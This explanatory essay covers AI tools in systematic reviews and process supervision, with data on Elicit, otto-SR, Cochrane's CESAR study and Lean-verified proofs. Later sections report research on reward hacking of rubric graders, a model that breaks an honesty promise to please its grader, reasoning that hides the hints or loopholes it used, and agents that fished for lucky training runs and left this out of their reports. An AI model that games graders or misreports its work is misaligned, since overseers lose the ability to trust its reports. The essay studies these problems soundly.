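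Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues report the most detailed outside test of extraction in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*. They took seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences and tried to have Elicit extract 90 variables, such as the species studied or whether the article declared its funding. For each variable, they refined the instructions up to five times on eight articles. Elicit got at least seven of the eight right for 70 of the 90 variables. Accuracy tended to fall on eight new articles. They did not test Elicit on the numbers that go into a meta-analysis, which often appear in figures and tables that their version of Elicit couldn't read.

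Other models have a related weakness. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The models' extractions were mostly correct but often left out key information. A supervisor who checks each number against its linked passage would approve nearly all of this work, because the links lead only to what the model extracted. The supervisor would have to read the articles to find the omissions.

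### The same question on a different day

Lagisz and colleagues also repeated the extractions from different user accounts, with the same articles and the same instructions. Then Elicit changed its default algorithm in May 2025, before they had analysed the data, so they ran everything again:

| Compared with the first run | Same value | Same supporting quotation | Same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
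| Different user account | 90% | 46% | 30% |
| New algorithm | 77% | 10% | 0% |

These results are awkward for anyone who wants to supervise steps, because most of the reasoning they approved in the first run would have been missing from the second, even where the answer was the same. The company also changed the algorithm without publishing its technical details, so a team halfway through a review could end up with data from two different methods. A different quotation isn't necessarily a problem, though, since an article may name its study species in several places. Some of the changes could also be corrections, so the 77% doesn't show that the new algorithm was worse.

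Searches vary too. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* reports that several studies got different papers and different results when they put the same query to AI tools at different times. Yet when the writer asked Elicit several times, in different words, whether vaccines cause autism, it correctly answered each time that studies have consistently found no link. A few missing papers won't change an answer backed by that much evidence, but they could easily change the answer in a borderline case such as the invented iron trials.

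### Can a model judge bias?

In the revised otto-SR paper, agreement with the reference risk-of-bias ratings was 0.98 for RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, even though assessing risk of bias requires more judgement than screening or extraction and so should be harder for a model. Agreement was 0.95 for a scale used on observational studies and 0.74 for a tool used on studies of diagnostic tests. The three tools together covered 345 studies.

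An agreement of 0.98 is far higher than human reviewers usually reach with one another, and the choice of statistic may be partly responsible. Cao and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which can be very high when most studies get the same rating. Suppose two reviewers rate 100 trials. Both call 90 of them low risk, and each calls a different five high risk. They agree on 90% of the trials but never on which ones are high risk. Kappa is −0.05, but Gwet's statistic is 0.89. Otto-SR may have recognised the bad trials, but an agreement of 0.98 isn't enough to show that it did.

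The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a librarian's collection of studies, is less favourable. It concludes that general-purpose models working alone have not agreed with human reviewers enough to judge bias unsupervised. It also finds that combining human and model judgements may help with simple checklists, but the benefit drops sharply when questions depend on context.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had mixed results on what looks like one of the simpler tasks, checking reviews against PRISMA, whose items mostly concern whether a piece of information is present. Given the checklist, it checked 120 papers with 95.1% sensitivity but only 49.3% specificity. If a "positive" means that the paper reported the item, the model ticked about half of the items that human experts had found missing, so an editor who relied on it would let many incomplete reviews through.

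### Marking a tool against people who make mistakes

Nearly all of these scores depend on a reference standard, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct. For systematic reviews, the standard usually comes from a review people have already completed. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a two-year evaluation of AI across several stages of a review, measured performance against "fully human-generated gold-standard datasets". But human reviewers miss studies and copy numbers incorrectly, so a tool's correct answer can be scored as an error.

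Suppose a search returns 100 eligible studies, and the original reviewers recognise 80 of them. A tool keeps 76 of those 80, plus 15 of the 20 the reviewers missed.

| | Sensitivity scored against the original review | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 95% | 91% |
| Original reviewers | 100% | 80% |

If Cao and colleagues had treated the 12 Cochrane reviews as the truth, the 15 extra eligible studies that otto-SR found would have counted as false positives. This would have lowered the tool's specificity, and the reviewers would have looked better than the tool even though they found fewer eligible studies.

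For risk of bias, the reference standard may be worse. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* examined 8,656 judgements, from 575 Cochrane reviews, about whether knowing who got which treatment could have influenced the people measuring outcomes. It found that 22% were not in line with Cochrane's Handbook. A tool that followed the Handbook perfectly would agree with only 78% of these published judgements, and a tool that copied the reviewers' departures from the Handbook would agree with more.

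Developers can make this worse by tuning a tool to match human judgments. *From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT* describes a study that draws one trial from each of 100 Cochrane reviews. The researchers planned to use 25 of the trials to find the prompt that made ChatGPT's bias ratings agree best with human ratings, then test it on the other 75. Publishing this plan in advance protects the study against cherry-picking, but the chosen prompt could still be the one that best reproduces human mistakes.

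A better method is to have experts settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the tool. Cao and colleagues had blinded adjudicators review the original teams' extraction and bias ratings before using them as a standard. Lagisz and colleagues corrected the human data whenever Elicit's output revealed a mistake, but found only eight, less than 1% of the values.

Evaluators who check only the answers on which the tool and the reviewers disagree will miss errors that both made. They could also check a random sample of the matching answers against the original articles. If 2% of the matching answers were wrong, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Checking 150 answers is a modest amount of work for a study with thousands of data points.

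### How good is good enough?

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce reviews set out a joint policy on AI, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It holds reviewers responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI, and builds on RAISE, a set of guidance on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. In practice, according to *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026), reviewers should avoid a tool if the only evidence for it comes from its developer, or if nobody can monitor what it does. RAISE currently advises caution with every tool based on a language model, and reviewers must either check its output themselves or test the tool within their own review.

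Farhad Shokraneh, who specialises in systematic reviews, complained to The New Republic that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it". Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers have not agreed on what level of performance is good enough.

Cochrane is running a study called CESAR to find out how AI tools perform in real reviews. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. As in some drug trials, researchers compare the tools with a single control, here the usual human method, and can add or drop tools along the way. The team will compare human, partly automated and fully automated work on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. It will not test risk-of-bias judgements. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from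 48 submissions.

The team will stop using a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second rule is lenient in small samples. If a tool finds 45 of 50 eligible studies, its sensitivity is 90% and its interval reaches about 96%, so the team would keep using it. If it finds 450 of 500, its sensitivity is the same but the upper limit is about 92%, so the team would stop.

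These limits came largely from a survey of what people expect of AI. Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the lower limit is the level that three-quarters of users would want a tool to exceed. This is a sensible way to start when nothing better exists, but it doesn't establish how many studies a review can miss without its conclusion changing.

CESAR should help to answer that question by tracing each error through to the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner calls it the first study to measure how AI errors affect a review's conclusions. The otto-SR team also recalculated meta-analyses, but only after people had corrected the data. The CESAR team will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much the results vary, but this won't catch changes like the one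 Lagisz and colleagues encountered when Elicit updated its algorithm.

Gartlehner, who has a leadership role in the study, also works at RTI International, which invested in one of the tools, Nested Knowledge, in 2024. Gartlehner discloses this and has no personal stake in either tool.

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) still presented CESAR in October as a way to fill a gap in the evidence. A month earlier, Cochrane (2026) had expected findings before the end of the year. The early impression of Cochrane's editor-in-chief, reported in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, is that each review has so far taken longer with the tools than by hand, partly because both the people and the AI need a lot of training. The editor also worries that nobody can check whether a closed commercial model tends to favour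 trials that make one drug company look good.

### Could the process be the gold standard?

If human reviews are an unreliable standard, perhaps evaluators should stop comparing results with them. Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues roughly this in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), saying that people should focus on whether the AI's process is credible and transparent, not only on its outcomes. People already tolerate some errors when humans do all the work, so a well-documented, transparent process could reasonably serve as the gold standard.

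This would avoid penalizing a tool for finding studies that people missed. A full record also lets other researchers locate and correct a mistake, which a bare conclusion doesn't. But a gold standard has to separate good tools from bad ones, and transparency often can't. If two tools document every decision, their records could look equally complete even though one misses two eligible studies and the other misses nine. People measured how often human reviewers make mistakes by checking the reviewers' work against the original articles, and AI's work can be checked the same way.

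Evaluators could also test the protocol itself by giving the same written instructions to several tools or teams and seeing where their answers diverge. If competent readers interpret a rule differently, the rule probably needs rewriting, whoever is following it. Lagisz and colleagues suggest a similar use of Elicit, to check whether a team's data extraction instructions are clear.

But a disagreement doesn't show whether the rule or the reader is at fault. When Elicit failed on 20 variables after five rewrites, the instructions may still have been vague, or the tool may have been unable to do the task. Agreement is also weak evidence that a rule is good, especially if the readers are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes.

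## Does rewarding an AI for good steps make it reason well?

Tools such as otto-SR and Elicit follow a protocol because their developers built its steps into the software. Developers can also reward a model during training for each good step it takes. Research on this kind of training began with school mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is right, and has since spread to medicine.

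### How a process reward model works

A process reward model estimates how likely each step in another model's reasoning is to be correct. To build one, developers have a model write many solutions to a set of problems. People or another AI model label the steps as right or wrong, and the process reward model learns to predict those labels. Developers can then use its scores to pick the best of several answers, or to reward the model that writes them.

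Suppose a patient takes 2 iron tablets a day and a box holds 28 tablets. How many boxes does the patient need for 8 weeks? A model writes three solutions:

- **A:** 8 weeks is 56 days. At 2 tablets a day, that makes 112 tablets. 112 ÷ 28 = 4 boxes.
- **B:** A week has 14 days, so 8 weeks is 112 days. At 1 tablet a day, that makes 112 tablets. 112 ÷ 28 = 4 boxes.
- **C:** 8 weeks is 56 days. At 2 tablets a day, that makes 112 tablets. 112 ÷ 28 = 3 boxes.

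A process reward model might give these (invented) scores:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All steps multiplied | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | right |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.002 | right |
| C | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | wrong |

Someone who checks only the final answer will give A and B the same grade, because B's two mistakes cancel out. The step scores differ for A and B, and they also show where C went wrong.

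Multiplying the scores estimates the chance that every step is correct, which makes sense for a short calculation but works badly for a systematic review. If a system screens 5,000 records and is 99.9% likely to be right about each, the chance that it makes no mistake is only 0.7%, yet the review may be excellent. Some developers use the lowest step score instead, but then one difficult record sets the whole review's score. Neither rule accounts for how much each step matters to the conclusion.

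### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training. The DeepMind team trained one language model only on whether its final answers to grade-school math problems were right, and another to imitate solutions written by people.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
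|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained on answers more often used faulty reasoning to reach them. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. That model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its reasoning included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

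The figures for faulty steps are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to find a fault, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues then generated 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose among them. For the model trained on human-written solutions, this cut the share of right answers with a faulty step to 3.5% when the reward model was trained on step labels, and to 4.4% when it was trained only on whether final answers were correct. The second reward model had apparently learned to check steps, since its scores matched the step labels 85% of the time but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

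The researchers warned that this result might not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards right steps. But a review of iron supplements has only a few possible conclusions (they help, they don't, or nobody knows), so a careless reviewer could easily reach the right one by luck.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels then chose one solution from as many as 1,860 for each test problem. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the three methods scored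 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

That comparison is imperfect because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with labels from the large process reward model. The models trained on step labels performed best regardless of how much data they used.

Today's models solve such problems easily, but two features of these experiments still matter. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model could not learn to game the scores. In both studies, the people labelling steps could also see the correct answer. Ought wanted process supervision for questions whose answers nobody knows yet, where labellers would not have that help.

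### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how AI projects developed, lists the company's reasons. Single steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and intermediate steps are hard to check. Using a model to judge the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the system learns to score well without doing better work, and the judging model then has to be retrained. DeepSeek trained the first version with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format.

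DeepSeek had similar trouble with a reward model that rated how helpful answers were. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how a model can learn to earn high ratings while getting worse at complex reasoning.

"Inevitably" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from one company's early attempts. But DeepSeek's first two objections apply at least as well to systematic reviews as to general reasoning. Appraising a trial could count as one step or twenty, and experts often disagree about whether a colleague has appraised a trial correctly.

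Researchers have since tried to avoid paying people to label steps. One common method has a model continue from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the known correct answer. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.25. As in process supervision, each step gets its own label, but the label is based only on final answers. On a hard question, a sound early step can get a low label because the model fails later, and a flawed step can get a high one if the model tends to reach the right answer anyway, as in solution B.

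By 2026, researchers generally considered step scores useful but unsafe to rely on alone. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that step scores help models learn faster, but that a model trained mainly on them can exploit the scorer's flaws. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that process reward models usually performed poorly on mathematics harder than their training problems, and that they did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

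*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most of this work still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. It extends step scores to systems that look up documents, so its scorer has to check both the logic of each step and whether the documents support it. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for biologists' written laboratory procedures.

Another approach replaces the scoring model with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a model that scores steps is as opaque and easy to game as one that scores answers, and proposes automatic checks on the form of each step's output instead. A program like this could confirm that an AI reviewer had given every included trial a bias rating, but not that the ratings were fair.

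### Checking steps against medical guidelines

Medicine has written standards against which reasoning can be checked. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built Med-PRM, a process reward model that compares each step of a diagnosis with clinical guidelines, textbooks and research articles. To create the training data, a small language model answered medical exam questions, and a search system found relevant documents for each question. A larger model then labelled every step, using the documents and the correct answer. Med-PRM learned to predict these labels from the question, documents and reasoning, without seeing the correct answer. The researchers report that their labels matched doctors' judgements better than labels based on repeated continuations. Preparing the training data cost less than $20.

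On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta improved as follows:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.8% |
| Most common of many answers | 74.9% |
| Answer with the highest total Med-PRM score | 78.2% |

The scores helped, but almost two-thirds of the improvement came from generating many answers and taking the most common one, which needs no guidelines. Choosing the solution with the best score, regardless of how common its answer was, gave an accuracy of 77.0%.

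A scorer that checks steps against documents will also repeat the documents' mistakes. If it had used the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* when the book still described thrombolysis as unproven, it would have marked down a doctor for recommending a treatment that saves lives.

### Rewarding the steps of evidence-based medicine

The system described in *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest thing to training an AI on a professional protocol. Evidence-based medicine teaches doctors to work in five steps: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the whole process. Clinicians helped the researchers turn these steps into 26 yes-or-no criteria. An AI judge applied the criteria to 300 examples, and the researchers used the results to cut the list to 15. They merged overlapping criteria, rewrote ones that seldom applied, and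 removed any that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of examples met. A medical expert made the final edits.

Dropping criteria that almost every answer meets makes the score more informative, because they rarely distinguish one answer from another. But the same filter could remove the criterion that checks for a rare and dangerous mistake, such as ignoring an allergy, unless the expert put it back.

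During training, the model could search for evidence several times before it answered. The judge graded each step only on the criteria relevant to it. For a first search, it looked at how the model framed the question and sought evidence, but not at appraisal, because the model had no evidence to appraise yet. Zhang and colleagues combined these grades with a reward for the final answer:

total = (how the final answer compares with other attempts) + 0.05 × (how the step compares with similar steps)

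They tested two small models on seven sets of medical questions:

| Reward during training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer, plus one grade for the whole process | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer, plus a grade for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Grading each step raised accuracy by 5.8 points on average. Grading the process as a whole hardly helped, apparently because a good early search could lose credit when a later appraisal was poor. Grading each step added only one to two points if the models had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

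These are among the best results for process supervision outside mathematics. But every model that received step grades was also rewarded for right answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if nobody knew the answers.

The step grades are also a poor guide to which model to trust. DeepSeek-R1 and the trained 4-billion-parameter model both met 48.5% of the criteria for appraising evidence, and the smaller model scored higher on assessing the whole process (19.1% against 14.6%). Yet DeepSeek-R1 answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.2% for the smaller model. The larger model presumably knows more medicine, which the criteria don't measure.

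One of the researchers' own examples shows how a model can reason well from old evidence. In it, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four skin patches. A model without the special training chose three drugs because more antibiotics should cover more disease. The FaithMed model identified four patches as a sign of the milder form and chose two drugs, based on a source that recommended them for that form. Its reasoning was much better, and its answer was evidently the one the exam expected. But since 2018, the World Health Organization's leprosy guidelines have recommended all three drugs for both forms.

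### Better scores and worse answers

FaithMed's criteria are one example of a rubric reward, a training score based on how many expert-written criteria a response meets. Developers use rubrics mainly for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer to check. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, then

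reward = Σ(wₖ × sₖ) ÷ Σwₖ

For a question about iron tablets, a rubric might give 5 points for reporting what trials found, 3 for giving the size of the effect, and 2 for mentioning side effects. A response that omits only the size of the effect scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. A response that covers all three but also invents a trial scores 1.0, because the rubric has no criterion for invented trials.

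Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether quality keeps rising with the score. They trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

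| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so a developer who watched only the training score would have had no reason to stop. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model's performance peaked at step 200 of training and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

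Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted statements that were only roughly on the right topic. People make the first mistake too, for example when an assessor ticks a PRISMA item after finding only one of the several details it covers.

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong AI judges to compare the model trained with the strong grader to the original, untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The loss of accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, although judges without a rubric may simply dislike long answers.

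In real training, it can be hard to tell which flaw in a grader a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the flaws themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the normal score whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, sometimes within 70 training steps and sometimes only after more than 450. It tended to find a flaw sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

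Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 with the normal grader, but lowered it to 36.1 with the grader that rewarded self-praise. Real graders probably don't have a bias this large and simple, but they do sometimes reward self-praise. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that responses gained credit by stating that they were correct or had met the rubric, and that scores fell when graders were told not to reward such statements. At one stage of training, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those questions.

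Human reviewers get similar credit when readers take their word that they followed PRISMA. *OPD Before RL* uses a familiar remedy, requiring the grader to quote the passage that meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. Neither method can add a criterion missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

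### Learning to please the grader

A model can exploit a grader's flaws without representing the grader. But some models do seem to form beliefs about what their grader rewards and act on them. This is hard to detect, because a model that tries to score well behaves the same as one that tries to do the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies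 then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader over the company's leaders, and much more strongly than the early version did. If it had mainly followed the leaders, it would have broken its promise more often in the last column, where they want the task finished. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, though its strength varied between tests.

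OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. The experiment also didn't involve grading a model's steps. But the same problem could arise when steps are graded. A model like the late version might search widely and appraise trials carefully only when there were signs that someone would check. Its work would pass inspection during training, and users would discover the careless work only when they gave it tasks that nobody was grading.

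### Are the written steps the real ones?

Grading steps also assumes that a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the steps it writes down are the ones that produced its answer. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that this might not be true, since most of the computation happens inside the neural network. In their face-mask example, the model multiplied by the right number but gave a nonsensical reason for doing so.

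Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. A model that switched to the hinted answer had probably used the hint, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out for brevity.

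In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but on most tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These models are old, and the questions were easy enough that a model could answer without writing much down. On a long calculation, a model may need its written steps to get the answer, which would make those steps harder to fake. The experiment still shows that a supervisor can read a plausible, detailed explanation and learn nothing about what decided the answer.

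More recent evidence is less direct. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30–32% of runs but did what the grader would reward in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of runs, a model did what the grader would reward without mentioning the grader, though some of these could be coincidences. Some models can also hide what they are doing from the people or systems monitoring them.

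In an AI-written systematic review, this problem affects some steps more than others. A search query is an action, so a supervisor can rerun it and see what it finds. The list of included trials and the numbers in the meta-analysis also determine the result directly, whatever the model wrote about them. But the model's stated reasons for excluding a trial or calling it biased could be rationalisations. Suppose a model tends to exclude trials with unwelcome results and always cites a real but minor flaw in their design. Each explanation would look acceptable by itself. The supervisor could catch this by changing a trial's results but not its methods and checking whether the model still excludes it.

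### What AI agents leave out of their reports

A model's final report may not be revealing, even when its reasoning is. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. After an adjustment for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

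Both agents made their results look better than this. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on.

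Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the agents were cheating deliberately or were confused. Most of the statements in the reports were accurate, but the reports misled by omission, just as a sponsor would mislead readers by commissioning three reviews and publishing only the most favourable one. The logs showed what the agents had done, so a supervisor should read them and treat the report as a claim to check. But reading the logs took human effort, and the researchers concluded that people would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

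In a separate test, research agents didn't reliably follow a process even when they had explicit instructions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents ignored rules about how long to spend exploring ideas, how often to get reviews from AI tools, and how long their papers could be. These rules are among the easiest to enforce, because software can check the time spent, the number of reviews and the paper's length without judging the quality of the research.

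## When does checking the steps secure the conclusion?

Supervising an AI agent's research takes a lot of human effort because people have to judge each step. In mathematics, a computer can now check the steps, and people accept some conclusions based on that check alone.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released it only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Reading the code at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

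A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had made four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the vetted statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
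4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check is the strongest form of process supervision, because in Lean a valid step from true premises always has a true conclusion. So if the axioms are true and every step is valid, the theorem must be true, even if the AI didn't understand the proof or was trying to please a grader.

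A systematic review can reach a false conclusion even when the trials are honest and reviewers carry out every step properly, because the trials were unlucky or because nobody published the ones that found no benefit. New evidence can also overturn a review's conclusion without revealing a mistake in the review, whereas adding a true premise to a valid proof never overturns its conclusion. In the invented iron trials, adding trial D turned a significant benefit into an uncertain one.

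### Is it the right theorem?

Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave managing it to humans.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its standard type of whole numbers, which includes 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still compiles it. This mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can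 write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", whatever the statement means.

Real projects have this kind of gap. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

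Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false.

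The checking program can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report, according to their account in skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to release notes from Lean (2026), a separate checker did not have this bug but had another one, and Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both. This is why the fourth check on the Riemann proof used so many programs. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

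Systematic reviewers face specification risk whenever they turn a question into eligibility criteria, because the criteria may define a different question. Someone who wants to know whether iron will help may get a careful answer about severe fatigue in the first year. Even if the criteria match the question perfectly, the reviewer still has to rely on fallible steps.

### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. With fifty steps, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. For a 95% chance of getting all fifty right, each step would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

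Inspection can help a great deal. If a supervisor catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that all fifty steps are right rises from 36% to 90%. If the supervisor catches only one in ten, that chance rises to just 40%.

How many errors a second checker catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cochrane has two people screen each study so that one can catch what the other misses. Suppose each screener misses 10% of eligible studies, and the team keeps any study that either of them picks. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of eligible studies. Two copies of one AI model with the same instructions may miss nearly the same studies, and the team would then still lose almost 10%.

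Most pairs will fall somewhere between these extremes. If φ is the correlation between the two screeners' misses, the share that both miss is

0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation (φ) | Eligible studies that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

People's mistakes are correlated too. If an abstract never mentions that the trial tested iron, both human screeners will probably reject it. But two people usually differ in more ways than two copies of a model do.

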